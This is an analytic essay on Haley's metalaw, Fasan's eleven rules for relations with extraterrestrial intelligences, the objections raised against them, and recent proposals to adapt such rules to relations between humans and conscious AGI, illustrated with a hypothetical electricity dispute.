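# Metalaw: Andrew Haley's proposal for legal relations with non-human intelligences, and its use for AI

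## Haley's 1956 proposal: treat other beings as they wish to be treated

Metalaw is a proposed body of law for relations between intelligent beings of different kinds. The American lawyer Andrew G. Haley named it in a 1956 paper for a congress of rocket engineers in Rome, and he had extraterrestrials in mind. His basic rule is to treat others as they wish to be treated, not as you would wish to be treated in their place. Ernst Fasan, an Austrian lawyer, expanded the idea into eleven rules in 1970. A few legal scholars have since asked whether such rules could govern relations between humans and advanced artificial intelligence, but no state has made metalaw part of its law.

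### A radio lawyer and a gap in the law

Haley (1904–1966) worked in radio regulation before he turned to space. Doyle, a lawyer who once worked in Haley's firm, records in the biography *Andrew G. Haley* (2024) that Haley helped draft the law creating the Federal Communications Commission, the American radio regulator, and then spent five years on its staff. During the Second World War he ran Aerojet, a rocket company he had founded with the engineer Theodore von Kármán and others. By the mid-1950s he had served as president of the American Rocket Society. In October 1957, days after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, he was elected president of the International Astronautical Federation, a group of rocket societies from many countries.

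Haley was working on the legal question of how high a country's territory extends. The Chicago Convention of 1944, the main treaty on civil aviation, gave every state complete sovereignty over the airspace above its territory but set no upper limit to that airspace. An old maxim of property law set no limit either, since it extended a landowner's rights all the way to the sky. Hardly anyone needed an answer until July 1955, when the United States and the Soviet Union both announced that they would launch satellites for the International Geophysical Year, a joint research programme due to begin in 1957. A satellite would pass over many countries, and it was unclear whether it needed their permission.

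Lawyers had already suggested limits on how high a state's territory should reach. John Cobb Cooper wanted it to extend as high as science allowed the state to exercise control. Haley objected that a technically advanced state could then extend its empire into deep space. Oscar Schachter, a United Nations lawyer, proposed stopping at the height where air no longer lifts an aircraft. Haley rejected that too, but accepted it in February 1957, after von Kármán calculated for him that aerial lift ends at about 275,000 feet, or 52 miles.

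### From Chicago to Rome

In November 1955 Haley took a 72-page paper, *Basic Concepts of Space Law*, to the Rocket Society's meeting in Chicago. Its main claim was that lawyers should not simply extend existing law to space. He thought international law had decayed into the self-serving law of individual nations. He also objected that even good international law would be law only for humans. "But what of the other intelligent and purposeful beings who may exist", he asked, in a passage quoted in *Making Outer Space Legal* (Radulescu, 2025).

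Haley argued, roughly, that human law presupposes human nature. He was persuaded by astronomers' estimates of the odds that other intelligent beings exist. If such beings do exist, he reasoned, they will have developed in environments unlike ours, and we must assume that they differ from us in kind. Applying human law to them imposes human needs on creatures who may not share those needs. So the fact that a rule works among humans is not enough reason to apply it to them.

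*Space Law and Metalaw: A Synoptic View*, the Rome paper of September 1956, named this conclusion "metalaw", a term that Time magazine reported Haley had modelled on "metaphysics". The paper also applied the idea to the Golden Rule. Human law is anthropocentric, meaning that it builds on human needs and values, and Haley argued that the Golden Rule is anthropocentric too, even though many traditions teach it (he cited Aristotle, Confucius and the Jains). Under the Golden Rule, I consult my own wishes and assume that yours resemble them. That assumption holds well enough among humans but could be lethal between beings of different kinds. For example, a host who fills the room with oxygen may kill a guest whose chemistry cannot bear it. Haley therefore made the other party's wishes the standard.

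Haley held that only one principle of human law carries over to relations with other beings, which he called "absolute equity". He did not define the term precisely, but he used it to say that there may be indefinitely many natures, each with its own framework of natural law. This implies that no being's nature may serve as the standard for another's. In his 1963 book, *Space Law and Government*, he further concluded that enforcing our legal concepts on other intelligent beings is *malum in se*, wrong in itself, and that humans may use no force of any kind in setting up relations with them. Freitas (1979) reproduces this conclusion in *Xenology*, a survey of speculation about extraterrestrial life. Haley did allow "purely protective means" to keep "inferior beings" from harming us, though calling any beings inferior seems at odds with absolute equity.

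For explorers he laid down two conditions. No ship may land on a planet where there is reason to believe life exists until

- its crew has satisfactorily ascertained that landing and contact will injure neither the explorer nor the explored, and
- the inhabitants have invited it to land.

Haley interpreted injury broadly. The Rome paper listed things about human visitors that might affect other creatures, including radio waves, engine heat, nuclear radiation, germs, telepathy and the impact of human ideas and customs.

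Haley imagined a sovereign Authority to enforce these rules. It would license the use of resources beyond the airspace, and it would forbid any visit until "intelligible contact" had taken place and it was satisfied that neither side faced a physical or psychological hazard. Colonialism would be illegal from the start, and human settlements on the Moon and planets would be independent. Doyle calls this vision "almost romantic", which seems fair. The Authority's jurisdiction covered only the Earth and its ships, so metalaw as Haley first wrote it is mostly a restraint that humans place on themselves.

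Haley wrote that the landing conditions were so necessary that "it would be better to destroy mankind" than to allow their violation. Radulescu quotes this sentence from the 1956 Rome paper, while Freitas gives a shorter version, about metalaw in general, and dates it to 1958. Both may be right, because Haley constantly reused his papers, adding a new title and a page or two of fresh introduction for each audience. He appears to have made the statement first in 1956 and repeated it in 1958. *Space Law and Metalaw: Jurisdiction Defined*, his 1957 article in the Journal of Air Law and Commerce, was another reworked text, which he had already read in Washington and Stuttgart that spring. Fasan later took the opposite position from Haley's, and his rules require no species to commit suicide.

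The first response in Rome was discouraging. Antonio Ambrosini, a retired professor of air law, told the session that existing law would cover interplanetary flight with a few small changes, and that jurists do not like to build without experience to draw on. He then summarised Haley's new principle as "Do unto others as you would have them do unto you". Haley had rejected that very rule in the morning, and he replied that the professor "has not the slightest idea what I said".

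Ambrosini also had a point. One of the Roman maxims he offered as sufficient was *alterum non laedere*, do no harm to another. This is very nearly Haley's first landing condition, and it does not obviously require the other party to be human. What metalaw adds is that the other being decides what counts as harm.

### The Spanish precedent

In Chicago and again in Rome, Haley appealed to Francisco de Vitoria and Francisco Suárez, Spanish thinkers of the sixteenth and early seventeenth centuries, and to the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius. He had studied them, partly in the original Latin, as a law student in the 1920s under the international lawyer James Brown Scott. He took from them the idea of natural law, which holds that reason can discover principles that stand above anything a government enacts.

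The Spaniards had used such principles against their own country during its conquest of the Americas. They argued that the inhabitants had rights no Spanish decree could cancel, and they resisted the claim that new land belongs to whoever occupies it first. Haley expected humans to be in the conquistadors' position when they met other beings. Humans had done great damage to other humans by forcing their concepts on them, and he expected worse where the two sides did not share a nature.

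The analogy illustrates the danger well but supports the remedy less well. Vitoria defended the peoples of the Americas because they were rational human beings with governments and property of their own, so his argument rested on their likeness to Europeans. Haley needed an argument that started from the differences between humans and other beings. He tried to get one by proposing many frameworks of natural law, which meant giving up the single human nature from which the Spaniards had reasoned.

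The two also disagreed about visits. Vitoria's principle, as Freitas summarises it, was that people may travel to any land they like so long as they do not harm the natives. Haley kept the ban on harm but also required an invitation. This is a large addition, because Vitoria's rule lets travellers arrive uninvited and judge for themselves whether they are doing harm, and the history of the Americas gives reason to distrust that judgment.

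### Did metalaw serve American satellites?

Radulescu, who works at the Smithsonian's National Air and Space Museum, argues that talk of extraterrestrials also served American policy. The American government wanted to establish that satellites may fly over other countries, first for science and later for surveillance. In her account, the possibility that outer space contains beings with claims of their own helped to justify this, because it implied that states cannot extend their borders upwards indefinitely and that outer space is a different kind of place from the air, with a different law. She adds that talk of contact supported the push to regulate radio frequencies, on which a satellite network would depend.

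Part of her evidence is the timing. Soviet observers first attended the Federation's congress in August 1955, where they announced a satellite programme, and Haley brought up other intelligent beings that November. A year later in Rome, with the Soviet Union now taking a leading part, he made these beings the centre of his paper. The rest of her evidence comes from the Chicago paper, where Haley wrote, in the passage about where national sovereignty should end, that mankind may use space only "to the detriment of no other intelligent creature".

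This shows that Haley handled the two questions together while overflight was under debate, but not that he raised one for the sake of the other. Radulescu cites no letter, memorandum or instruction showing that he did, and at the crucial steps of her argument she says that his points worked "tacitly" or "indirectly but logically".

Some of the evidence in Doyle suggests otherwise. On 7 June 1955, before either government had announced a satellite, Haley told a Rotary Club lunch in North Carolina that space beyond the air should be as free as the oceans. His recommendations there did not mention extraterrestrials, so he evidently did not need them to argue for free space. When he defended satellite overflight, he argued that states had consented, because the programme was public and none had objected. In Chicago he also took a position that would be strange for someone clearing the way for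 spy satellites. He maintained that no craft may cross a country at any height without its express or implied permission if there is even a remote possibility that the craft could gather intelligence.

Not everyone at the time saw the two subjects as one, either. The Harvard Crimson's *How High the Moon* (1957), which announced a lecture by Haley a few weeks after Sputnik, mentioned his suggestions about alien races in a single sentence and then turned to sovereignty as the problem of immediate concern. The evidence shows little more than that metalaw was convenient for American policy.

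### Do two followers of the rule cancel each other out?

In 2021 the criminal lawyer Michael Bohlander argued in *Metalaw* that Haley's rule largely defeats itself. If A and B both follow it, each must treat the other as the other wishes, but neither may expect to be treated as it wishes itself. Each therefore owes the other something that the other is not entitled to ask for, and unless their expectations happen to be identical, the two commands cancel out.

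He illustrates this with a case adapted from the space lawyer Patricia Sterns. Humans and an extraterrestrial ally win a war together. The ally customarily enslaves and eats the defeated, and it expects the humans to join in. Refusing would offend it beyond repair, so Haley's rule seems to require them to take part. But the humans can invoke the same rule and ask to be excused because taking part would violate their fundamental values. The ally must then respect the humans' wishes.

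The general argument does not work. It depends on the claim that A may not expect to be treated as A wishes, which Haley's rule does not imply. If both parties follow the rule, B treats A as A wishes. Suppose A prefers written messages and B prefers speech. Then A speaks to B, B writes to A, and both are content. Haley designed the rule for cases like this, where the parties' wishes differ and the Golden Rule goes wrong.

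The rule cannot satisfy both parties when their wishes are incompatible, as when A wants constant company and B wants to be left alone. The objection therefore shows that the rule leads to conflict in some cases, but not that it contradicts itself. This is still a serious problem, because people most need law when their wishes conflict.

The case of the cannibal ally is more complicated than Bohlander allows. It is not clear that the ally's demand falls under Haley's rule, which concerns how others wish *to be treated*. A wish that humans should eat a prisoner is mainly about how humans treat somebody else. Haley also wrote as though there were always one explorer and one explored, but this case includes a third party. The defeated are intelligent beings too, so the rule protects them as much as the victors, and they presumably wish not to be eaten. If the ally's demand counts, the rule therefore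 gives humans incompatible commands, even if they have no values of their own to defend.

S. W. Greenwood, whom Freitas quotes, raised a blunter objection. Taken literally, the rule requires an Earthman to do whatever an alien desires. If the alien wanted his vehicle, equipment and crew, the rule would clearly require him to hand them over, which is intolerable. Haley could have replied that his landing conditions protect both the explorer and the explored from injury, and that he permitted protective measures. But he never said how these limits rank against the rule itself. Bohlander makes a stronger objection. He points out that no higher body exists to settle such disputes, so the parties would have to compromise, and the rule does not tell them how. Haley's Authority could not settle the disputes either, because it would have had power only over humans.

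### Finding out what others want

The rule is also hard to start applying, because treating others as they wish requires knowing what they wish. Freitas (1977), in *Metalaw and Interstellar Relations*, observed that finding out requires some interaction, which may itself do the damage the rule is supposed to prevent. He had in mind the cargo cults of New Guinea, whose followers, after long contact with Western goods, came to believe that spirits would deliver shiploads of these goods to the faithful. Even knowing that a more advanced civilisation exists might change the course of a society.

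Haley's precautions run into this problem. He required intelligible contact before any visit, which is sensible because a radio message can't carry germs. But his list of things that might affect other creatures includes radio waves and human ideas. The Authority would have to be satisfied beforehand that contact was safe, but much of what it needed to know could come only from contact.

Going slowly helps, because listening discloses nothing to the other side and a signal commits both parties to less than a landing does. Freitas cites the historian W. H. McNeill, who thought that a first contact need not have drastic effects if humanity were free to accept or reject what it was offered, but expected the end of civilisation as we have known it if humanity were not. McNeill was thinking of humans as the ones contacted, but his reasoning applies equally when humans contact others, and it supports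 Haley's insistence on an invitation. Requiring an invitation cannot help with the first message, because nobody can consent to receive it before it arrives.

Freitas also reports that George S. Robinson, an air and space lawyer at McGill University, asked who decides what counts as injurious under the ban on injury. If humans decide, the standard is anthropocentric again, and if the other beings decide, humans lose their say in a relationship to which they are a party. Haley's rule clearly favours the second answer, at least where the injury is to the other side, so Greenwood's case of the alien who demands the crew arises again. Haley had predicted in Rome that lawyers, scientists and sociologists would soon work out a substantive statement of metalaw, but he did not attempt a full one himself.

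## Fasan's eleven rules of 1970 and how he derived them

Haley gave metalaw a basic rule and some conditions for landing, and predicted that others would soon work out the rest. Ernst Fasan did much of that work in his 1970 book *Relations with Alien Intelligences*. He wanted rules that any intelligent species, or "race" as he called it, could derive by reason alone, so he began with features that he thought all such species must share.

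### Who counts as a partner

Fasan did not extend his rules to everything that lives. A "partner of metalaw" must meet five conditions:

- it is alive
- it is intelligent
- other partners can physically detect it
- it exists or acts in three-dimensional space
- it has at least a rudimentary will to live.

Accounts of the book differ on what Fasan meant by intelligence. Freitas lists it together with consciousness, free will and empathy. *Ihmisen ja tekoälyn vuorovaikutuksen metalait* (Raskulla, 2023), a Finnish article on metalaw for humans and AI, lists logical thought, free will and the ability to learn. Fasan wrote that life is intelligent "if it can understand itself", which suggests something like consciousness but does not mention empathy.

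This matters because a species could be clever without caring about anyone else. Bohlander warns against assuming that advanced beings will be ethical, and points out that the Nazis rationally used the science of a very advanced country to pursue an utterly immoral policy. A clever species without empathy would be a partner on Raskulla's list. If Fasan required empathy, metalaw would not cover that species, or some of the encounters that humans have most reason to fear. Raskulla adds that Fasan does not explain how we could recognise an intelligent being.

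### From entropy to equal rights

Fasan's derivation begins with the observation that living things struggle against entropy, which is roughly a measure of disorder. They build order inside themselves, and evolution equips them with more and more information for doing so. Intelligent beings do the same consciously, by choosing whatever seems least harmful to them. This gave Fasan an interest he could attribute to every partner, whatever its chemistry.

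Fasan used Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative to explain why a being that wants to avoid harm to itself should also spare others. The imperative is to act only on a maxim one could will to be a universal law. For example, a would-be murderer could not want everyone to murder, because he would be among the victims. Kant suited Fasan's purpose because he held that moral principles apply to every rational being and do not depend on what is typical of humans.

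Freitas reconstructs the rest of the argument roughly as follows. Harming intelligent life increases its disorder, so species must avoid harming one another, and a species under attack may defend itself. A species with a will to live will not consider itself inferior. It may not consider itself superior either, because then every species could do the same. All species therefore have equal rights in principle, and since nobody is sovereign over an equal, each may govern itself.

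When interests collide, survival comes before improvement, because a species must exist to develop. No species may demand that another damage itself to help, so helping is a matter of ethics and not of law. A species that causes damage must repair it, because its victims would otherwise be inclined to retaliate by force. Agreements are binding because breaking them harms those who relied on them. Every partner exists or acts in three-dimensional space and so needs room to live.

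The step to equality seems to me the weakest, because a species could want to live and still believe that another species matters more. Kant's test also helps less here than Fasan thought. "My species is superior" fails as a universal maxim, but "the more intelligent species is superior" does not contradict itself when everyone adopts it. Fasan would have to show that no rational being could will it, which is harder.

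Fasan proposed working out the details in a second stage, based on the *Pure Theory of Law* (1934) by the jurist Hans Kelsen. As Bohlander describes this method, one deduces specific rules from general ones almost mechanically and excludes considerations of policy. The exclusion is attractive because policy would reintroduce human preferences. Bohlander objects that lawyers in virtually every jurisdiction have long since given up the idea that deduction alone can produce specific rules. Fasan's own rules illustrate the difficulty, since one cannot deduce how much living space a species should have from the premise that it needs some.

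### The eleven rules and their ranking

In Fasan's order, the rules are:

1. No partner may demand the impossible.
2. No species has to obey a rule if obeying would in practice be suicide for that species.
3. All intelligent species have, in principle, equal rights and value.
4. Every partner has the right of self-determination.
5. Species must avoid any act that harms another species.
6. Every species has a right to its own living space.
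7. Every species may defend itself against another's harmful acts.
8. Preserving one species takes priority over developing another.
9. Whoever causes damage must restore the integrity of the damaged party.
10. Partners must keep their agreements and treaties.
11. Helping another species is a basic ethical principle, but not a legal duty.

Fasan put the ban on demanding the impossible first because a duty to do the impossible would go against life, law and logic. The exemption from self-destruction came second because he considered self-preservation the most basic instinct of life. Equality came third. It too rests on the will to live, and he thought further legal relations could not develop without it.

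This order makes sense because the top two rules limit what any other rule can require, and they would be useless if the others could override them. Suppose one species has wrecked another's planet and could restore it only by using up everything it needs for its own survival. The victims are its equals and have a right to repair. If that right ranked higher, they could insist on repair even though it would wipe out the offender, which Fasan's ranking prevents. The drawback is that the first real duty towards another species, as he noted himself, appears only at number five.

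The ranking of the rules after that is less clear, though it matters when they conflict. Freitas presents the whole list in descending order of importance, but in the text that Bohlander reproduces, Fasan introduces the rules after the ban on harm as "terms of equal validity". He does not make clear whether they are equal only to one another or also to the ban on harm.

In 1998 Fasan reduced the list to three rules. Two were a ban on harming other species and a right to living space. Raskulla gives the other as autonomy of will, while Adam Korbitz, in a chapter of Vakoch's *Extraterrestrial Altruism* (2014), gives it as self-defence, citing the same pages of Fasan's article. Autonomy would protect a species from rulers who did it no other harm, whereas a right of self-defence permits force. Neither version keeps the exemption from self-destruction as a separate rule.

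### A colony ship in Earth orbit

Bohlander imagines a ship that arrives in Earth orbit carrying all or most of the members of a nomadic species. Unless humans destroy the ship, they risk enslavement or extinction. He asks whether the human laws against genocide and extermination, which grew out of wars between humans, would still forbid destroying it. He does not apply Fasan's rules to the case, but it is a good test of them.

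The nomads and humans are equals, and both have a right to govern themselves, a right to living space and a claim not to suffer harm. Humans have no legal duty to help, so they need not offer the nomads a home out of kindness. However, if the nomads would die without somewhere to settle, and humans would lose only room for future growth, preservation takes priority over development, which favours the nomads.

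In Bohlander's case, humans could lose far more than room for growth, and waiting to find out whether the ship is hostile could be fatal. Fasan's rule lets them defend themselves against harmful acts that another species has "performed". So far the ship has only arrived, and it is unclear whether the rule covers a threat.

If sparing the ship would mean human extinction, humans need not spare it, because the exemption from self-destruction outranks the ban on harm. But the nomads can invoke the same exemption. No rule can oblige them to leave if leaving would kill them, and the ban on harm does not bind them if they can survive only by harming humans. Each side may do what its survival requires, roughly as if there were no law.

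If the threat is enslavement, the exemption does not clearly apply, because an enslaved species may survive. Humans would have to rely on their right of self-defence, which conflicts with the nomads' right not to be harmed. Fasan may have ranked these rights equally, in which case his ranking cannot settle which one prevails.

Bohlander argues that self-defence, combined with the priority of preserving one's own species, might justify exterminating another. This misreads the preservation rule, which puts one species' survival above another's *development* and doesn't cover cases where the survival of both is at stake. His conclusion is still largely right, because the exemption from self-destruction can support it and Fasan's rule on self-defence doesn't require proportionality. In a 1965 proposal that Freitas reproduces, M. Seara Vázquez did limit the force allowed. Humans could conquer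 a threatening species only as far as necessary to remove the danger, "without striving to exterminate them". A limit like this would require humans to try disabling the ship before destroying it.

As with Haley's rule, no court or arbiter exists to decide any of this. Fasan's rules make a treaty binding once the parties agree to it, but give no guidance on reaching agreement. In his 1986 version of the rules, which Korbitz describes, the science fiction author G. Harry Stine added a duty to settle conflicts by non-violent agreement. This is sensible, but it does not help two species that have tried to agree and failed.

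### Would Kant have agreed?

Bohlander also doubts that Kant's categorical imperative can support Fasan's rules. Kant refused to treat the imperative as a basis for the Golden Rule, so he might not have approved of using it for Haley's revised rule either. This is a bigger problem for Haley than for Fasan, who could give up both versions of the Golden Rule and still argue directly from the imperative. But neither man answered Hegel or Schopenhauer, who had long before attacked the imperative's foundations, and Fasan mentions such criticism only briefly.

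Bohlander's other example is Kant's argument, in an essay of 1797, that one may not lie even to a murderer who asks where his intended victim is. Bohlander considers this absurd and suggests that Kant may have misapplied his own principle, since refusing to lie makes the victim a mere means of keeping the principle pure. Fasan's system can probably avoid this result. Although he derived a requirement of honesty from Kant, a species that had to deceive an attacker to survive could appeal to the exemption from self-destruction, which ranks higher.

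In 1977 Freitas welcomed the eleven rules as a major step forward, but by 1979 he had decided that the categorical imperative was a serious flaw. Kant divided creatures into the rational and the rest. Freitas thought there might be several higher orders of awareness, as far beyond ours as ours is beyond that of simpler creatures. He argued that the imperative could not govern relations between such different orders, just as it cannot guide human dealings with beehives.

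Freitas therefore tried to derive metalaw from entropy alone, in a system he called "thermoethics". Its main principle is that living beings should act to minimise the total entropy of the universe, or equivalently to maximise its "negentropy", meaning order or information. Three duties follow, in order of priority: avoid destroying order, preserve it, and create more of it. Freitas used these duties to derive many of Fasan's rules, including those on restitution, treaties and impossible demands. He also held that self-defence is lawful only if it destroys less order than it saves.

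The main change is that Freitas gives equal rights only to beings of equal negentropy. Those with more negentropy have greater rights and deeper responsibilities. He also included a "Rule of Submission", under which a species should willingly submit to the ordering acts of a more negentropic one, provided the information gained exceeds the entropy suffered. Many human colonisers believed something very similar about themselves. Haley had proposed metalaw largely to prevent their conduct from being repeated, but this rule would give future colonisers a legal argument for it.

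Thermoethics also has a problem with physics. A living thing keeps itself in order by releasing heat and waste, which adds more disorder to its surroundings than it removes from itself. Taken literally, the main principle would therefore count against most of what living things do. Freitas could reply that his real concern is accumulated information, but he would then need a way to measure it and compare it between two civilisations. In the case of the colony ship, thermoethics is meant to resolve the deadlock that Fasan's rules produce, but nobody could do the calculation, and each side would have a strong incentive to produce a figure that favoured itself.

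### Evidence from one species

All of these systems come from humans reasoning about the only civilisation they know. Fasan denied that this made his rules anthropocentric. According to Raskulla, he argued that they give intelligent extraterrestrials the same kind of rights that humans have, and he called them "intelligento-centric", or centred on intelligence. His argument addresses the objection that the rules favour humans, but not the objection that humans have wrongly assumed everyone shares their idea of a fair arrangement.

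George S. Robinson, the space lawyer who had asked who decides what counts as injury, made this second criticism. Korbitz reports that in 1969 Robinson criticised Haley's reliance on natural law and wanted lawyers to work more like cultural anthropologists, by studying how people in different environments form values when they meet wholly alien ideas. In a 2013 article in the Journal of Space Law on the biochemical foundations of metalaw, he argued, according to Raskulla, that the rules depend on human biology as well as culture and will probably fail for that reason.

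Fasan's five conditions give him a partial defence. They exclude any species with no will to live, so he doesn't have to prove that every possible mind wants to survive. But two species can meet all five conditions and still disagree about what counts as harm or how much space they need. A species that lives on starlight might consider the space around its star its living space and a passing human ship a trespasser. Both sides could accept Fasan's rules and still disagree about whether the ship had broken them.

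Another species might not have the concept of a rule. Bohlander, in *Joining the "Galactic Club"*, points out that extraterrestrials may not recognise "rights" or "duties" as humans understand them. A hive mind might have no use for rights among its members, though he allows that it might accept rights between hives. Fasan's rules would suit such a hive fairly well, because they assign rights to whole species. This is awkward for humans, who usually think that individuals have rights too. If the colony ship carried most but not all of its species, the species would survive the ship's destruction, and Fasan's list contains no separate right for the individuals on board.

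Fasan himself conceded much of this. In a passage that Korbitz quotes, he wrote that without knowing anything about other intelligent species, "we cannot therefore definitely establish rules of Metalaw". Bohlander thinks this makes universal metalaw premature. Nottingham Trent University (2026) answers this kind of objection by arguing that law routinely prepares for unlikely events with grave consequences, such as constitutional emergencies that may never happen. But public lawyers who plan for those emergencies know a great deal about the people their plans will govern. The comparison therefore supports deciding in advance what humans should do much more strongly than it supports making rules for other species.

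### Power, and a more modest use for metalaw

Even correct rules might not matter if one side could ignore them. Bohlander argues that power politics underlies relations between human states even in peacetime, and sees no reason to expect anything better from extraterrestrials. A party that cannot back up its position will have little influence on a compromise. Korbitz adds a worry based on the astronomer Seth Shostak, who thinks any extraterrestrials we encounter are likely to be machines, and the first machine intelligence in a region may dominate it permanently. Such an intelligence would have little need for equal rights.

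Power does not make law worthless. Bohlander observes that international law can come to bind the states that created it. But states usually have long dealings with one another, and each has some reason to care about its reputation. Two species meeting for the first time would have no such history, and a much stronger side might not expect to need the other's goodwill later. The objection from power is therefore most serious in the situation Haley and Fasan wrote about.

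Bohlander concludes that lawyers should work out how humans ought to behave instead of guessing how extraterrestrials would. He thinks metalaw can still help by testing and stretching traditional attitudes. Humans could settle which of their values they would refuse to bargain away, and he recommends human rights law as a guide, which earlier writers on metalaw had largely ignored. He also wants research into a law of armed conflict that covers conflict with other species. Humans have not yet decided whether their ban on extermination protects anyone but themselves, and they could decide this before meeting any extraterrestrials.

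## Metalaw rewritten for humans and AI

Raskulla notes that Fasan's book about extraterrestrials touches briefly on robotic ones, which would cope with the distances between stars better than organisms. Fasan did not discuss robots that humans might build. Freitas did in 1985, as a matter of ordinary American law, and a version of Fasan's rules for humans and AI followed in 2020.

### Aliens and robots before American law

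Freitas (1977), in *The Legal Rights of Extraterrestrials*, asked what would happen to an alien who landed in an American park. American law gave rights to "persons" and treated animals and machines as property. It defined an animal as any non-human living being that could move voluntarily. The alien would fit that definition, so the law would presume it was an animal until someone showed otherwise. Since it had no owner, it would count as a wild animal, and the wildlife authorities could declare an open season on it. Cruelty laws might not protect it, because most exempted invertebrates.

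Freitas's solution was a test from the philosopher Roland Puccetti, under which any being that can take a moral attitude is a moral person and should also be a legal person. Freitas mentioned in passing that intelligent machines could meet this test, and he found that perfectly acceptable. But he preferred that Congress create a new category, the "extraterrestrial person", with rights and responsibilities based on metalaw.

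The online version of *The Legal Rights of Robots* (Freitas, 1985) does not mention metalaw, Haley or Fasan. Freitas started from the fact that the law treated robots as inanimate property, so a robot could neither commit a felony nor be murdered. He argued that a self-aware robot that could make moral choices should count as a person. He was wrong to expect that most new homes would offer a household robot by 2010, but he saw early that human law would fit such a person badly. A robot's mind is software, which its owner can copy, erase or move to another body, and he concluded that any rights should belong to the software.

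### What Muzyka changed

In *The basic rules for coexistence*, Muzyka (2020) applies metalaw to artificial general intelligence (AGI). He uses the term for an AI that is conscious or capable of consciousness, though most people use it more broadly, for any AI with human-level abilities across many tasks. He notes that most proposals for regulating AI deal with the liability of its producer or owner, whereas he considers an AGI that nobody owns.

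Raskulla sets his rules beside Fasan's and sees two main differences between AGI and aliens. Unlike aliens, AGI is made by humans, and it would share their territory, the Earth and increasingly the space around it. He keeps some of Fasan's rules almost unchanged, including the ban on harm and the duty to keep agreements, but changes others considerably.

Fasan's sixth rule, on living space, makes sense for species from different planets, but humans and AGI would use the same land and power stations, so Muzyka tells them to agree on how to share resources. The revised rule is more realistic but weaker in one respect, because it replaces an entitlement with a duty to bargain, and a party with little to offer could end up with very few resources.

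The eighth rule originally put the survival of one species ahead of the development of another. In Muzyka's version, human welfare and expansion must not obstruct the independence, sovereignty and development of AGI, and the same holds in reverse. He adds a duty for humans to protect AGIs from malicious humans, and for AGIs to protect humans from harm by other AGIs.

Raskulla traces this duty to AGI's human origin. Humans owe some protection to a form of life they have created, and because AGI is autonomous, it owes protection in return. The philosophers Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) similarly argue in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* that if we created AIs with human-like moral standing, we would probably owe them more than we ordinarily owe strangers. Dividing the work this way is also practical, since humans are usually better placed than an AGI to restrain other humans.

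Muzyka also makes two smaller changes. Fasan excused a species from any rule if following it would amount to suicide. Muzyka's version, as Raskulla summarises it, forbids others to demand such compliance, which restrains the party giving the order but leaves it less clear whether the other may disobey. Fasan also treated helping another species as purely a matter of ethics, whereas Muzyka says that a party should help in serious situations if it can sustain the effort.

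### A dispute over electricity

Suppose a heatwave leaves a region short of electricity. An AGI there is using a data centre to improve its own abilities, and the grid operator must cut power to either the data centre or several hospitals.

Fasan's rule on living space doesn't settle this dispute, because the hospitals and the AGI can both claim the same grid. His eighth rule is more useful because it puts the survival of one species ahead of the development of another. If that rule can also cover a few hundred people, the hospitals should keep their power, because patients may die without it, while the AGI would lose only some development.

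Under Muzyka's rules, the operator would first look for an agreement. A sensible one would have dealt with shortages in advance, perhaps by guaranteeing the AGI enough power to keep running and giving hospitals priority for the rest. Without an agreement, the revised eighth rule, taken literally, favours the data centre, because it does not allow human welfare to obstruct an AGI's development. Muzyka presumably did not intend this, and his rule on helping in serious situations favours the hospitals, since the AGI can pause its project for a day without much harm. But it is odd that the patients have to depend on the rule about assistance when Fasan's original would have protected them directly.

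If the operator has to cut off the data centre completely, the effect on the AGI also matters. Freitas asked whether a program's right to life would be a right to run or only a right to remain in storage. He thought that never running a stored program would be like keeping a human in a permanent coma. On this view, a day without power is closer to an anaesthetic than to death for the AGI, provided that somebody switches it back on. A patient on a ventilator could die if the power were cut, so humans have the stronger claim in a short emergency, but this would not justify keeping the AGI off for good.

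Unlike the disputes with extraterrestrials that worried Bohlander, this one could be decided by a court or an energy regulator, but humans run both institutions, so one party would be judging its own case. The AGI may be better protected by the two sides' need to keep dealing with each other. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that basic private-law rights for AIs would encourage peace, because trade creates great value in the long run and violence destroys it. But that incentive lasts only as long as each side has something the other wants.

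### Which objections weaken

Raskulla contrasts metalaw, which gives both sides duties and expectations, with the Three Laws of Robotics from Isaac Asimov's fiction. Asimov's robots must not harm humans or let them come to harm, must obey humans unless this would cause such harm, and may protect themselves only when the first two laws allow it. Raskulla regards these laws as one-way commands, rather like the prompts people give to a chatbot. People who obey the law can expect it to protect them from others, but Asimov's robots can expect nothing in return for obeying. She also classes the European Union's AI Act as human-centred, and Kiškis (2023) describes current AI regulation as partly based on "human supremacy".

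She then asks how far the old objections to metalaw apply to AGI. The objection that no rule could suit every mind in the universe is weaker for AGI, because the rules need to cover only humans and a kind of mind that developed among them. She thinks AGI is more likely than aliens to share our values, concepts and needs, though this is not certain.

That seems right about concepts. An AI trained on human writing will have encountered the ideas of a promise and a right, which a hive mind from another planet might lack. It is less convincing about needs, where an alien could easily have more in common with us than an AI does. Aliens would presumably have evolved, which gives some reason to expect that they want to survive. An AI's wants depend on how people trained it, and it needs chips and electricity but not food or air.

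The objection from power may become more serious. Raskulla expects humans to meet AGI as separate nations or alliances, and notes that the United States, the European Union and China already approach AI differently. Muzyka's rules have two parties, humans and AGI, but in a real conflict each side might well include both. A state that relied on its own AGI for defence would have little reason to help other humans restrain it.

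Raskulla also asks why AI would need separate laws at all if it becomes conscious with our help, since humans do not renegotiate the social contract with every new generation. Part of her answer is that thinking about metalaw may help humans avoid repeating the way they have treated unfamiliar peoples. This is a good reason to think about metalaw, but it doesn't show that a conscious AI would be better off under a separate code than under the law that protects everyone else.

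### Telling a conscious AI from an imitation

Muzyka's rules apply only to conscious AI, so somebody has to recognise which AIs are conscious. Raskulla credits him with bringing this problem into the debate and finds it curious that nobody had raised it about extraterrestrials, though Freitas had touched on it in 1977. Freitas considered two tests for an alien, moral choice and self-awareness, and warned that observers might disagree about whether it had displayed either.

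The problem is harder for AI because a language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing, much of it about feelings, so it could describe feelings whether or not it had any. An alien that described its feelings on arrival could not have copied the description from us. Raskulla notes that AI has already passed the Turing test, in which a machine tries to convince people in conversation that it is human, and that critics think the test mainly measures how good an impression the machine makes. We reasonably assume that other people are conscious because they resemble us, but an AI does not resemble us in the same way.

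She would prefer to rely on developers who understand how a system works, but she admits that nobody knows how consciousness arises even in living things. Developers also have money at stake, since an AI that nobody may own is hard to sell.

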